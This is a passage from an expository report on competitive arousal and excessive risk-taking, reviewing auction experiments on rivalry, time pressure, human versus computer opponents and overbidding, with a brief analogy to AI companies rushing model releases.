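# Competitive arousal, rivalry and excessive risk-taking, from auctions to AI releases

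## What counts as an excessive bid or an excessive risk

Competitive arousal is the bodily and emotional activation that a contest produces in its participants. Psychologists have studied it mostly in auctions, where bidders sometimes pay more than they intended, and they trace it chiefly to rivalry, time pressure and an audience. According to the competitive arousal model, this state weakens deliberation and strengthens the wish to win. The same could happen wherever people compete directly under time pressure, such as in a takeover battle or at an AI company that rushes out a model because a specific competitor is about to release one. The question is when competing makes people take risks that they would reject outside the contest.

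*The Bidder's Curse* (Lee and Malmendier, 2007) recounts that Roman legal scholars argued over whether an auction was void if the winner had caught "bidder's heat" (*calor licitantis*). It is hard to show that a particular bid was too high, partly because the answer depends on what the bid is compared with. Researchers have used at least four benchmarks, and they can disagree about the same bid.

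### Auction forms and kinds of value

Experiments on bidding use four forms of auction, which Klemperer (2004) describes in *A Survey of Auction Theory*. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. If Anna would pay up to €60 for a lamp and Ben up to €50, Ben drops out at €50 and Anna gets the lamp for about that price. In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls until somebody accepts it. Dutch flower buyers sit at desks with buzzers and watch a clock whose lights show the falling price. If Anna buzzes at €45, she pays €45 and never finds out how much longer Ben would have waited.

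The other two forms use secret bids. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays that amount. If the bids are €45 and €38, the price is €45. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the runner-up's bid. If the bids are €60 and €50, the price is €50. eBay uses essentially the second-price form, as Ku (2000) notes in *Auctions and Auction Fever*. Bidders enter a maximum, and the site raises their bids for them as far as necessary.

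Real bidders treat Dutch and first-price auctions differently, although in theory both pose the same problem, since bidders must choose one price without seeing what the others will do. Ku reports that laboratory studies typically found higher revenue in first-price auctions, while a field experiment with collectors' trading cards found about 30 percent more revenue in Dutch ones. For the study of arousal, the important difference between auction formats is whether bidders can respond to each other, as they can repeatedly in an English auction but not in a sealed-bid one, where each bidder makes a single decision alone.

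The kind of value an item has matters as much as the form of the auction. With private values, each bidder knows what the item is worth to her, and other people's opinions would not change that, as with an antique she wants for her own living room and will never resell. With common values, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. Oil companies bidding for a drilling lease, for example, all want the same oil, but each relies on its own geological survey. The company with the most optimistic survey tends to win and to have overestimated the lease's value, which economists call the winner's curse. Many items have both kinds of value. A painting's worth to a buyer may depend mostly on how much she likes it, but also partly on how much other people would pay for it later.

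### Arousal and its measurement

Adam, Ku and Lux (2019), in *Auction Fever*, define arousal as activation of the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for fight or flight. They separate integral arousal, which comes from the auction itself, from incidental arousal, which comes from other sources such as energetic music, an espresso or a visit to the gym.

Skin conductance is a common measure of arousal. The sympathetic system drives the sweat glands in the palms, and moist skin conducts electricity better, so researchers pass a small current between two electrodes, usually on two fingers, as *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (2026) describes. The recording has a slowly drifting level with short peaks on top. In *Measuring Emotions in Electronic Auctions*, Adam (2010) takes the level as a sign of general arousal. A peak typically comes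 one to three seconds after an event, such as being outbid, and Adam takes its height as a sign of how strongly the event affected the person.

Heart rate comes from an electrocardiogram, which times the beats by recording the heart's electrical activity. Heart rate is harder to interpret because the calming parasympathetic branch also affects it, and acts faster than the sympathetic branch. Adam, Ku and Lux used the intervals between beats to compute an index meant to reflect the sympathetic branch's effect. The index averaged 3.52 in participants who had just done a hurried, competitive matching task to energizing music, and 2.80 in those who had done a slower, easier version to "spa" music. The experiment lost 26 of its 144 participants to loose electrodes and noisy signals.

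Neither measure shows reliably whether a person is eager or afraid. In the *Facial thermal variations* experiment, emotional pictures produced larger skin responses than neutral ones, but pleasant and unpleasant pictures produced responses of the same size. A bidder who is thrilled to be ahead and one who dreads losing could therefore have the same skin response. Heart rate helps a little, since according to Adam it tends to slow briefly after unpleasant events and quicken after pleasant ones. But a meta-analysis cited in *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* found that positive emotions produce weak and highly variable bodily reactions, if any, and that researchers could not use these reactions to tell one positive emotion from another. Researchers therefore also have to use questionnaires to find out what a bidder feels.

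Skin conductance is hard to use as evidence of weakened deliberation because it also varies with attention and mental effort, according to *Native and non-native language contexts differently modulate mood-driven electrodermal activity*. A bidder may therefore sweat because they are thinking hard.

Arousal does not necessarily mean worse judgment. In the Iowa gambling task, which Adam describes, players draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. Before they could say which decks were which, healthy players already showed larger skin responses when about to draw from the bad decks, and chose the good decks more often. Patients with damage to a part of the prefrontal cortex lacked these responses and chose badly, even when they could correctly name the bad decks. Arousal accompanied better choices in this task, but Ku cites other experiments in which more aroused people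 offered more for lottery tickets and less for insurance. A physiological recording can therefore establish that a bidder was aroused, but judging whether the bid was too high requires a separate standard.

### Four standards for overbidding

The bidder's own earlier limit is the standard closest to the everyday idea of getting carried away. Ku uses it to define auction fever as bidding above the maximum one chose beforehand. Her most striking example is a classroom auction of a $20 bill among executive MBA students, in which the second-highest bidder also had to pay but got nothing. By $18 only two bidders were left, and they kept going until the price reached $2,000. The winner, who lost $1,980, admitted bidding "well over my self-imposed limits".

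Passing a limit proves that the bidder changed course during the auction, but not that the change was foolish. In the $20 auction, when one student bid $20, the other had already bid $19 and would lose all of it by stopping. A winning bid of $21 would cut that loss to $1. As long as bids rose by a dollar at a time, a bidder who believed the opponent was about to give up had a reason to bid once more. By the time the bidding reached $1,200, the auctioneer had raised the step to $50, and that reason no longer held. To get back in front, a bidder now had to add $100 to their own last bid in order to win $20, so even an immediate victory cost $80 more than quitting. Both students had passed their limits long before that point, but the later bids are the ones that are hard to defend on financial grounds.

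Raising a limit can also be sensible because other people's bids carry information. Suppose a dealer decides to stop at €1,000 for a painting she means to resell, then sees two specialists bid past that figure. She has learned something about what the painting would fetch. Klemperer notes that bidders in an ascending auction learn about the item's worth from when others quit, provided that values have a common part and there are more than two bidders. With purely private values, others' bids give no such reason to raise a limit. The standard also misses anyone who sets a reckless limit and sticks to it.

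A fixed price elsewhere gives a test that works without any knowledge of the bidder's mind. Lee and Malmendier followed eBay auctions of a board game, Cashflow 101, while two retailers on the same site sold new copies for $129.95 (later $139.95). In 42 percent of the auctions the final price was above the fixed price. If the fixed price is certain to remain available, the most that a rational bidder should offer is her own value or the fixed price, whichever is lower. If the offer might disappear, the ceiling rises. For a bidder who values the game at *v*, more than the fixed price *p*, and who expects the offer to survive the auction with probability α, it becomes

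(1 − α)*v* + α*p*.

If a bidder values an item at $200 and a fixed-price offer of $130 has an even chance of surviving, the bidder can rationally bid up to $165. A single bid of $150 is therefore little evidence of overbidding. Lee and Malmendier's stronger argument is that, even with this uncertainty, rational bidding should keep the expected auction price below the fixed price, whereas the average price in their data was above it.

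The test assumes that the two offers are the same and that the bidder has seen both. Podwol and Schneider (2011), in *Testing for Nonstandard Behavior in Auctions in the Presence of Unobserved Demand*, show how easily this assumption fails. Their listings for "Casino Royale" DVDs included two different films of that name, in regular and collector's editions. One seller had abbreviated "collector's edition", so a search for the full phrase would miss that offer. They also re-examined Lee and Malmendier's data and attributed most of its cases of significant overbidding to coding errors, which makes the 42 percent figure look much less reliable.

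Even a clean comparison with the fixed price shows only that the buyer could have paid less. The item may still be worth more to the buyer than the price paid, as Freeman, Kimbrough and Reiss (2017) stress in *Opportunity cost, inattention and the bidder's curse*. In their laboratory experiment, participants had to give up paid work to look up the fixed price. When the work paid well, auction winners who had not looked it up earned more overall than those who had, even though they occasionally overpaid. The comparison can also miss an overbid. Someone who pays $120 for a game that is worth $80 to him has overbid by $40, but a comparison with a fixed price of $130 would not show it.

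When an item has a true value, that value is the most solid standard for judging a bid excessive. Adam and colleagues auctioned jars of coins that held €2.37 or €11.85, and anyone who won the larger jar with a bid of €13 lost €1.15, whatever their tastes. But participants had to guess the value by looking at the jar. If three bidders guess €9, €12 and €15, their average is almost exactly right, yet the one who guessed €15 is still likely to win. Such a loss proves that the bidder paid too much, but it doesn't prove that the bidder was excited. Outside the laboratory, few goods have a true value that a researcher can look up. Gift certificates come close, and Adam and colleagues cite a study in which 41.1 percent of eBay auctions for Amazon certificates ended above face value. For goods with private values, experimenters assign the value themselves by telling a participant that the item is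 worth, say, €60 to her and paying her the difference between that and the price.

An assigned value also lets researchers calculate the bid that theory recommends. In a second-price auction with private values, that bid is exactly what the item is worth to you. Suppose it is worth €60 and you bid €70. If the best rival bid is €50, you pay €50, as you would have if you had bid €60. If the best rival bid is €65, you win the item but pay €5 more than it is worth to you. Bidding the extra €10 can lose you money but can't make you any, whatever your attitude to risk.

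Excessive bids are harder to identify in a first-price auction. Suppose you and a rival each have a value equally likely to lie anywhere between €0 and €100, and your rival bids half of his. Your bid *b* then wins with probability *b*/50, and if your value is €60, your expected profit is (60 − *b*) × *b*/50, which is highest at *b* = 30, where it equals €18. Bidding €36 instead gives up only 72 cents of expected profit and raises the chance of winning from 60 to 72 percent. A cautious person might well prefer the higher bid. Lee and Malmendier list risk aversion among the explanations that experimenters have explored for high bids in first-price auctions.

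A bid above the theoretical optimum shows that at least one of the theory's assumptions doesn't hold, and one of them is that bidders are indifferent to risk. Bidders may also have misunderstood the rules. Lee and Malmendier report that overbidding in the laboratory is large and persistent in second-price auctions but smaller and short-lived in ascending ones. If competitive arousal were the main cause, one would expect the reverse, because of the two formats, only the ascending auction lets bidders respond to each other's bids.

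### More risk and excessive risk

Risks outside auctions need the same care. Imagine a choice between €50 for certain and a coin toss that pays €100 or nothing. Both have an expected value of €50. Someone who picks the coin toss takes more risk but hasn't made a mistake, because people differ in how much they like or dislike uncertainty. If the same person picks the €50 when alone but the coin toss when facing an opponent, and nothing else differs, then the contest has changed their choice, and the added risk is excessive by their own standards.

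The condition "with nothing else changed" is hard to meet. Suppose the opponent already holds €60, and whoever finishes with more money receives a €40 bonus. The safe option now yields €50 and certain defeat, while the coin toss yields €140 or nothing, an average of €70. Choosing the coin toss is reasonable because finishing ahead now earns a bonus. A fair comparison would offer the same person the same bonus for finishing above €60 without an opponent.

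In this report, a risk is excessive if it is greater than the same person would accept outside the contest with the same information and payoffs. Lee and Malmendier use a similar standard when they ask whether bidders pay too much "relative to their willingness to pay outside the auction". The definition does not depend on the outcome, since an excessive risk can still turn out well. The payoffs must exclude the pleasure of beating somebody, even though people do value winning and a bidder who pays €10 extra for the thrill may have bought something she wanted. If the thrill counted as a payoff, no bid could ever be too high, because one can always suppose a thrill large enough to justify it. Lee and Malmendier make the same complaint about explanations that rest on a special utility from winning.

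An experiment by Bault and colleagues, which Adam describes, comes close to the comparison the definition requires. Participants repeatedly chose between two lotteries of different risk, either alone or while they could see the choices and results of one other player, who did not affect their earnings. The other player's presence changed their behavior. In later rounds they became more cautious beside a risk-seeking player and less cautious beside a risk-averse one.

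Laboratory experiments can compare choices made with and without competition, often by randomly assigning different people to compete or not. This shows the average shift but not which individuals went too far. Researchers can't observe a company making the same bid or launch without its rival, so they have to estimate what it would have chosen outside the contest. That estimate depends most on how much coming first was actually worth.

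## The competitive arousal model of auction fever

The competitive arousal model grew out of charity auctions of fiberglass cows, which Chicago had exhibited on its streets in the summer of 1999 as "Cows on Parade". The auctioneers expected the 65 cows in the live auction to sell for an average of $4,081 each. Ku reports that buyers paid an average of $32,300 and that one cow sold for $110,000. The 75 cows in the Internet auction had an average estimate of $3,217 and sold for an average of $18,051, with a top price of $65,000.

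A fiberglass cow has no obvious market price, so the auctioneers may have guessed too low. Prices like these therefore don't show that anybody got carried away. In their 2000 manuscript, *Milked for All Their Worth*, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan instead examined which bidders exceeded their own limits, and when.

### Three explanations for the broken limits

Malhotra and Murnighan drew a different prediction from each of three explanations. If bidders choose rationally, they exceed a stated limit only for strategic reasons, such as having learned something about a cow's value from other people's bids, and they never pay more than the cow is worth to them. If escalation of commitment drives them, those who have already put the most time into the auction are the most likely to exceed their limits. If competitive arousal drives them, they exceed their limits when the auction is nearly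 over and only a few bidders are still competing.

Ku reports considerable support for competitive arousal, some for escalation of commitment and little for rational choice. Bidders were more likely to exceed their limits toward the end of an auction, and also when few others were still bidding. Ku does not say how many bidders exceeded their limits or by how much.

In an ascending auction, broken limits will tend to come late and among few rivals even if everyone stays calm, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. A bidder cannot exceed a $10,000 limit until the price reaches $10,000, and by then most of the other bidders have dropped out. A fair test has to compare bidders who have just reached their limits, to see whether those with little time and few opponents keep bidding more often than those with plenty of time and many opponents. An Internet auction with a fixed closing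 time allows this comparison, since the price can reach somebody's limit days before the end. The comparison is much harder in a live auction, because the sale ends when the rivals stop bidding.

A stated limit may also be lower than the real one. Someone who hopes for a bargain might name $5,000 as her limit but know she would pay $8,000 if she had to. If she then bids $7,000 at the last minute, it looks like a lapse, but she is following her original plan. Malhotra and Murnighan allowed for this in their rational choice model by separating the stated limit from the reservation price, which is the most a buyer would pay. Nobody can observe a reservation price directly, so a late bid above the stated limit could reflect either calm strategy or excitement.

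Malhotra and Murnighan also had a theoretical reason for preferring arousal to escalation. They argued that auction fever is emotionally charged, whereas theories of escalation deal mainly with how people reason. But this assumes that emotion made the bidders break their limits, which is what the comparison was supposed to test, and the data did give escalation some support.

### Buying for charity

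The cow prices are doubtful evidence of overbidding because the sales raised money for charity. A buyer who paid $32,300 for a cow with an estimate of $4,081 may have thought of most of the money as a gift, and in the live auction a roomful of people could see it. If so, the gap between estimates and prices reflects generosity, or the wish to look generous, at least as much as excitement.

Charity explains less well why bidders exceeded their limits. A donor can decide in advance how much to give, so a limit of $10,000 may already include a large donation. If the donor then pays $15,000, charity alone doesn't explain the increase during the auction. It could still have contributed, because people mind exceeding a limit less when a charity gets the money, and seeing others give generously can change their idea of a fitting gift. Researchers can't separate these influences from arousal in the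 cow sales. The best answer to this problem comes from later laboratory experiments, in which aroused students bid more for jars of coins even though no charity benefited.

### From the cow sales to a causal chain

Malhotra and Murnighan attributed competitive arousal to competition and time pressure. Ku divided competition into rivalry with other bidders and social facilitation, the effect of merely being in front of other people. The psychologist Floyd Allport described rivalry in 1924 as involving "a kind of mild anger". Since Ku's division, the model's three triggers have been rivalry, the presence of onlookers and time pressure.

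In Ku's account, the triggers raise arousal, and aroused people keep bidding because they rely more on habit and think less carefully. Most of the evidence she gives for these steps comes from outside auctions. Volleyball players were more aroused before competing, on three different measures. People pricing gambles under time pressure deliberated less and tended to repeat the strategy they had used in earlier rounds. People performed better in front of an audience on tasks they knew well, but worse on new or complicated ones.

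The step from habit to higher bids is the least convincing. Ku argues that arousal makes experienced bidders bid more because bidding is a habit for them, and makes inexperienced bidders bid more because they can't think the situation through. But a dealer who has attended hundreds of auctions may be in the habit of stopping at her limit. If arousal strengthens habits, it should make her more disciplined. A confused beginner might just as easily stop bidding as continue. Something else has to explain why habit or confusion would lead to another bid, and the desire to win later became that explanation.

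Malhotra and Murnighan also proposed that competition and time pressure affect decisions differently over the course of an auction. In a diagram that Ku reproduces, competition makes decisions moderately worse throughout, and slightly more so toward the end. The harm from time pressure grows exponentially as the deadline approaches, and decisions are worst when the two are combined. These curves are hypotheses, and Ku designed an experiment that could have tested part of them.

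Her paper is a research proposal, with two experimental designs and no results. In the first design, 160 students would bid in groups of four for a lottery ticket with a prize of dinner for two. To create competition, the experimenter would seat some groups in a semicircle, where the students could see each other. The experimenter would also speak repeatedly of "competitive bidding" to these groups and tell them that they would compete again in a second task. Other groups would sit behind cubicle walls and hear nothing about competing. Everyone would have five seconds to respond to each price, but some would watch a clock that counted whole seconds and others a clock that counted hundredths.

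The clock varies how hurried bidders feel without changing how much time they have. A shorter deadline would change both, so if people bid worse, it might be because they had less time to work out a good bid, even if they weren't aroused. Ku also planned to ask participants about their limits and their feelings, and to have raters judge from videotapes how excited the bidders were. The proposed experiment would therefore have covered nearly the whole chain.

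The second design tested competitive arousal against framing, the way a choice is described. People tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Ku planned to remind some of her 120 participants that they had to bid enough "to win" and others that they had to bid enough "not to lose". If only the second reminder led bidders to exceed their limits, the cause might be how they saw the decision, with no special role for rivals or time pressure.

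Evidence from Dutch auctions conflicts with one of Ku's predictions. She expected these auctions, in which the price falls, to earn more than English ones because bidders with their "fingers on the trigger" would feel more competition and time pressure. By the same reasoning, fast Dutch auctions should earn more than slow ones, but Adam notes in *Measuring Emotions* that slow ones generally earn more. A common explanation is that bidders enjoy the suspense, especially when the price falls fast. If so, excitement makes them wait longer and pay less. Arousal may therefore raise or lower prices, depending on whether bidding or waiting is more exciting.

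Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan (2005), in *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making*, presented the model that later researchers cite. They also changed the definition of auction fever. In her proposal, Ku had defined it as bidding over one's limit, often with increased arousal. The 2005 definition, which Adam and colleagues quote, is "emotionally charged and frantic behavior" that can result in overbidding. The earlier definition left open whether bidders with auction fever are emotional, but the later one requires it, so evidence that bidders overpaid is not enough to show auction fever.

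*Emotions in auctions*, a thesis on why bidders overbid, lists Ku and colleagues among the researchers who found that the starting price and the number of bidders both influence overbidding. Neither finding shows that arousal is the cause. A low starting price can attract more people and get them to invest time early, so escalation of commitment could explain its effect equally well. The number of bidders is an ambiguous measure of rivalry. The thesis argues, contrary to Adam's earlier assumption, that a small number of bidders may feel more competitive than a large one. That would fit the cow sales, where bidders exceeded their limits more often when there were few of them. But if rivalry can be high in both a crowded auction and a nearly empty one, the model can explain almost any result. To test it, researchers would need to ask bidders how strongly they feel the rivalry, or vary the rivalry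 themselves.

Ku and colleagues relied on earlier research for the link between time pressure and arousal. According to Adam and colleagues, as late as 2019 only one paper had used physiological measurements to study the role of arousal in auction fever. In that paper, Adam, Krämer and Müller (2015) found that competition and time pressure increased both arousal and bids. This supports the model's first link, from competition and time pressure to arousal, but leaves open the later links from arousal to higher bids. Competition might make the heart beat faster and separately give people reasons to bid more. To find out whether arousal itself raises bids, an experimenter has to change arousal while keeping the auction the same.

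### The desire to win

Malhotra (2010), in *The desire to win*, turned from arousal to motive. He used "the desire to win" to mean wanting to win even when winning is costly and brings no strategic advantage. A bidder with this desire might pay €500 for a clock to keep another bidder from getting it. A collector who pays €500 because she loves the clock doesn't have this desire, and neither does a dealer who overpays today to scare a competitor away from future auctions.

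In his first study, Malhotra surveyed people in online auctions about their motives during the bidding. The desire to win was stronger when rivalry and time pressure coincided. Many such surveys question bidders afterwards, when they may have forgotten how they felt or come up with better-sounding reasons. However, the survey can't show that rivalry and time pressure created the desire, because people who badly want to win are also the most likely to still be bidding in the last minutes, against the last few opponents.

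The second study, a field experiment, partly addressed this problem. Auction sites email bidders when someone outbids them, and Malhotra changed the wording so that some messages drew attention to competitive motives and others to non-competitive ones. The competitive wording led to additional bids, but only when rivalry and time pressure were both present. Both groups received an email, so the reminder itself can't explain the effect. The result suggests that the desire to beat someone does affect bidding, but that a few competitive words aren't enough to bring it out in a slow auction without close rivals. The experiment is less informative about why the situation matters, because Malhotra varied the email and not the auction. Auctions with close rivals and little time left differ from others in many ways, including how likely one more bid is to win.

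In the third study, a laboratory experiment, Malhotra varied rivalry and time pressure and found that the desire to win mediated their effect on overbidding. Rivalry and time pressure strengthened the desire to win, bidders with a stronger desire overbid more, and this accounted statistically for at least part of the effect. The weakness of this analysis is that Malhotra controlled rivalry and time pressure but not the desire to win. Something else that rivalry produces, such as a belief that the opponent is about to give up, could make people both keener to win and readier to bid.

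Malhotra's three studies supply the reason for bidding again that was missing from the earlier chain, but arousal isn't needed to explain their results. Rivalry and time pressure could have produced the same results by making bidders calmly determined to win, as a chess player can want very much to beat an opponent while sitting still and thinking hard.

### Arousal from outside the auction

Adam and colleagues tested the link between arousal and bidding by itself, using tasks unrelated to the auction to raise participants' arousal before they bid. In all three experiments, participants made sealed bids for a jar of coins against two other bidders. The researchers chose this format for the first experiment because it minimized the excitement of bidding and rebidding.

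#### A competitive matching task

In Experiment 1, students did the matching task described earlier, pairing sequences of symbols for ten minutes. Those in the high-arousal group had seven seconds for each match and lost more points for being late than for being wrong. They also competed for prizes of €15 for the best performer, €12 for the second and €9 for the third. The low-arousal group had fourteen seconds for each match and rolled a die at the end for a similar amount of money. Heart measurements showed that the high-arousal group was more aroused.

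The aroused students then bid more. Adam and colleagues expressed each bid as its distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread. Among the 118 students with usable heart data, bids averaged 0.26 in the high-arousal group and −0.26 in the low-arousal group. This gap of about half a standard deviation is substantial for a task that ended before the auction began. Final prices were also higher, by €0.46 for a jar worth €2.37 and by €0.96 for one worth €11.85. The evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.070), partly because each auction had three bidders but produced only one price.

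If the matching task raised bids by raising arousal, as the model suggests, the students' heart measurements should help explain the difference in bids between the groups. Adam and colleagues tested this with a mediation analysis and found no significant effect through the heart measure. They suggest that the measure may vary too much from person to person, or that they took it too close to the task. Either is possible, and a noisy measure can easily hide a real effect. But without evidence that arousal caused the difference, the experiment shows only that the task as a whole raised bids. The two versions of the task also differed in difficulty, music and pay, and one of them had just put the students in a competitive frame of mind.

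#### An essay against one's own opinion

Experiment 2 removed the competition. Adam and colleagues asked students whether they favored tuition fees of €750 per semester, then had everyone write arguments for the opposite side. Some were assigned the task, while others read that the choice was theirs but that their help would be appreciated, and signed a form saying they were willing. People who freely argue against their own beliefs tend to feel uncomfortable, a state known as cognitive dissonance, and earlier studies had found that it increases skin conductance. Adam and colleagues relied on those studies and did not measure arousal themselves.

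The students who had a choice bid €1.98 on average for the small jar, against €1.62 among those who had none. Both averages are below the jar's true value of €2.37, so the typical student in either group did not overbid. The average winning bid in the no-choice group was €2.38, almost exactly what the jar was worth. In the choice group it was €2.75, so the average winner lost 38 cents. Because the highest of three bids won each auction, a moderate rise in everyone's bids was enough to turn a fair price into an overpayment.

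Five students in the choice group refused to write the essay, and Adam and colleagues left them out. This could distort the comparison, since nobody in the other group could refuse, but five students are too few to explain the result. Even if all five had bid nothing, the average in the choice group would have been about €1.85. It is harder to tell whether arousal explains the difference between the groups. Students who had just agreed to do someone a favor may have felt more committed to the experiment, or uneasy, and either feeling might have affected their bids.

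#### Pictures of sharks and pebbles

Experiment 3 tested online whether bidders notice the influence. Participants in England looked at 14 pictures set to music. One group saw things like fire, injuries, a roller coaster and a shark, with energetic music, and the other saw stationery, walls and pebbles, with calm music. They then bid on a photographed jar that held 82 pence, believing they faced two real opponents. The first group rated itself as more aroused (3.71 against 2.54 on a seven-point scale) and bid an average of 90 pence, compared with 81 pence in the second group.

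This is the weakest of the three results. With 235 participants and such varied bids, the raw gap of 9 pence is no larger than its standard error, so chance could easily produce it. The gap became statistically significant (p = 0.032) after Adam and colleagues adjusted for happiness. The shark pictures also made people less happy, and other researchers have found that good moods raise bids, so unhappiness may have hidden part of the effect of arousal. But the adjustment more than doubles the gap, and participants rated their happiness only after bidding. Adam and colleagues also excluded 26 people for unusually high bids, which is awkward in research on overbidding because the most extreme bids are the most interesting.

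The answers about awareness were clearer. No participants mentioned their emotions or the pictures when asked an open question about what had affected their bids. On a seven-point scale, both groups rated the influence of the picture task at just over 2, lower than anything else on the list. If arousal did affect their bids, they didn't notice it and so couldn't correct for it. But people are often wrong about their own reasons, so these answers are weaker evidence of the participants' motives than of their awareness.

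That caveat matters for the desire to win, because the aroused participants did not report a stronger focus on winning. They averaged 4.20, slightly below the calm group's 4.40. In their own words, 14 percent of the aroused group and 9 percent of the calm group mentioned wanting to win or to beat the others, a difference that could well be due to chance. Arousal may have affected thinking, since aroused participants reported concentrating a little less on estimating how much money was in the jar (p = 0.066). If these answers are accurate, arousal can raise bids without making people more eager to win.

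Adam and colleagues say they don't know how arousal produced the higher bids. It may impair judgment, as in the competitive arousal model. It may also lead people to misread their own excitement. In research on attraction, people aroused by crossing a shaky bridge seem to have mistaken the feeling for interest in someone they met there. A bidder whose heart is racing because of the music could similarly conclude that he really likes the item or really wants to beat the other bidders. If he thinks he likes the item, "auction fever" would not be specific to auctions, and he might overpay in an ordinary store too.

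### Measured and assumed links

No study has followed bidders through the whole chain. The table shows which steps each study supports with its own evidence and which rest on assumptions or other research.

| Study | Source of pressure or arousal | Evidence of arousal | Evidence on thinking or motives | Evidence on bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malhotra and Murnighan, 2000 | Late stage of the auction, few remaining bidders | No bodily measurement | Inferred from when limits broke | Bids above stated limits |
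| Malhotra, survey | Rivalry and time pressure in online auctions | No bodily measurement | Reported desire to win | None |
| Malhotra, emails | Competitive wording, with rivalry and time pressure | No bodily measurement | Wording made the desire to win salient | Additional bids |
| Malhotra, laboratory | Rivalry and time pressure | No bodily measurement | Desire to win as a mediator | Overbidding |
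| Adam and colleagues, Experiment 1 | Hurried, competitive matching task | Heart activity, which did not explain the bids | None | Single sealed bids |
| Adam and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Essay against one's own opinion | Assumed from earlier studies | None | Single sealed bids |
| Adam and colleagues, Experiment 3 | Pictures and music | Participants' own ratings | No increase in focus on winning | Single sealed bids |

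Malhotra's findings on how rivalry leads to the desire to win can't simply be joined to Adam and colleagues' findings on how arousal affects bids, because they studied different behavior. The cow buyers broke their limits during an auction, as prices rose and opponents answered. The students and online participants in the jar experiments made one offer each, so no opponent's reply could draw them past a limit. Arousal did affect their offers, and they may have settled on a higher figure from the start, but this isn't the loss of control in mid-auction that the model was meant to explain.

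The jar experiments also leave the role of rivalry unsettled. Because the experimenters, not the auction, determined who did the arousing task, the results support the link from arousal to bids. But they don't show that the arousal has to come from a rival, since neither a tuition-fee essay nor a picture of a shark involves an opponent. Every participant was also bidding against two other people, or believed so, which means arousal might raise what people will pay for anything or only what they will pay when there is somebody to beat. To find out which, an experimenter would have to ask aroused and calm people to price the same jar with nobody bidding against them, and then add the opponents, the deadline and the audience one at a time.

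## The separate effects of opponents, time pressure and audiences

Experimenters can separate the effects of time pressure and human opponents by changing the speed of the price clock and replacing human opponents with computers. Adam, Krämer and Müller (2015) did both in *Auction Fever! How Time Pressure and Social Competition Affect Bidders’ Arousal*, and Müller (2016) describes the experiments in detail in *Understanding and Supporting Decision-Making in Electronic Auctions*.

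In the first experiment, 240 students in Karlsruhe each took part in 15 ascending auctions with three bidders. The price started at 25 points, each worth 20 cents, and rose one point at a time until two of the three bidders had dropped out. It rose every half-second for half of the students and every five seconds for the other half, so reaching 70 points took about 23 seconds at the fast speed and nearly four minutes at the slow speed. Students bid against either two other students or two computer programs, and knew which. The programs repeated bids that students had made in earlier sessions, so their bids were about as competitive as people's.

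The software drew the item's value only after each auction, at random between 46 and 95 points. The value was the same for all three bidders and averaged 70.5 points. Since nobody had private information, bidders could learn nothing about the value from how long others stayed in. A bidder who was indifferent to risk should have dropped out at about 70 points, whoever the opponents were and however fast the price rose, and a cautious bidder somewhat earlier.

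| Opponents | Clock | Average bid at which losers dropped out | Average final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Fast | 69.09 | 70.53 |
| People | Slow | 64.48 | 68.51 |
| Computers | Fast | 64.88 | 68.68 |
| Computers | Slow | 66.09 | 68.14 |

Bids were clearly higher only when students bid against people on a fast clock. The fast clock did not raise bids against computers. On the slow clock, students dropped out 1.6 points earlier against people than against computers, which Müller tentatively attributes to unusually low bids in the last few auctions.

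Even in the fast auctions against people, winners paid on average almost exactly what the item was worth. That price was still high for these students, who generally disliked risk according to a separate test with lotteries. With the same information, payoffs and clock, students facing computers dropped out 4.2 points (84 cents) earlier. This comparison is close to the one that defines an excessive risk, although it involves different students. The students also weren't randomly assigned to human or computer opponents, because Müller ran the sessions against people first to collect bids for the programs to copy.

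### Human and computer opponents

Human opponents raised arousal. Müller divided each student's average heart rate in the 15 seconds before dropping out by the student's resting rate. The ratio was 1.018 against people and 0.997 against computers. For someone with a resting pulse of 70, the difference is about one and a half beats per minute.

*The Impact of Computerized Agents on Immediate Emotions, Overall Arousal and Bidding* (Teubner, Adam and Riordan, 2015) compared human and computer opponents in first-price sealed-bid auctions. Arousal and bids were both higher against people, as the competitive arousal model predicts. But higher arousal was associated with lower bids when participants faced people, and was unrelated to bids when they faced computers. Arousal therefore can't easily explain why participants bid more against people.

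The result makes more sense if arousal increases risk-taking. In a first-price auction, the risky choice is to bid low, which leaves more profit but a smaller chance of winning. In Müller's ascending auctions, the risky choice was to stay in. Aroused bidders may take more risk in both formats, by bidding low in the first and high in the second. The risky bid could also cause the arousal, since a participant who has decided to bid low has reason to be nervous.

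People may also think differently about human opponents. Teubner and colleagues describe a brain-imaging experiment in which participants played stone, paper, scissors. A region that is active when people think about others' mental states responded only when participants believed they were playing against a person. Trying to guess what an opponent is thinking may therefore change a person's bid even if they aren't excited. People also don't always react more strongly to human opponents. In one study that Teubner and colleagues cite, playing Monopoly against a computer made participants more aggressive than playing against a person, and another study found no difference in several kinds of computer game.

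Beating a person may feel better than beating a computer. In Müller's auctions, winning produced a larger skin response than losing (2.08 against 0.85 on a standardized scale), but it made no reliable difference whether the opponents were people or computers. Teubner and colleagues found stronger responses when the opponents were people. The two experiments used different auction formats, so it is unclear whether beating a person is generally more exciting.

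In a second experiment, with 216 students, Müller made human opponents more noticeable. All the students bid against people, but half also saw the bidders' nicknames and cartoon-like avatars. When asked whether they perceived the others as competitors, these students averaged 7.8 on an eleven-point scale, against 6.3 among the rest. Their final prices were only slightly higher, at 131.4 points against 130.6, a difference of 15 cents. The comparison with computers suggests that having human opponents matters, but making them more noticeable had little further effect.

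### Status and stress hormones

People may overbid against other people because winning brings status. *Pyrrhic victories* (van den Bos, Golka and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 70 rounds of sealed bidding. The participants were all men, and each bid against four computer-simulated opponents he believed were real. Nobody knew an item's true value, but each bidder received an estimate *x* that could be wrong by up to *ε* in either direction.

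Because of the winner's curse, the best bid in this auction is *x* − *ε*. The researchers measured overbidding as

κ = (*b* − (*x* − *ε*)) / *ε*,

where *b* is the bid. If the estimate is 43 and the possible error is 5, the best bid is 38. Bidding 38 gives a κ of 0, and bidding the full 43 gives a κ of 1.

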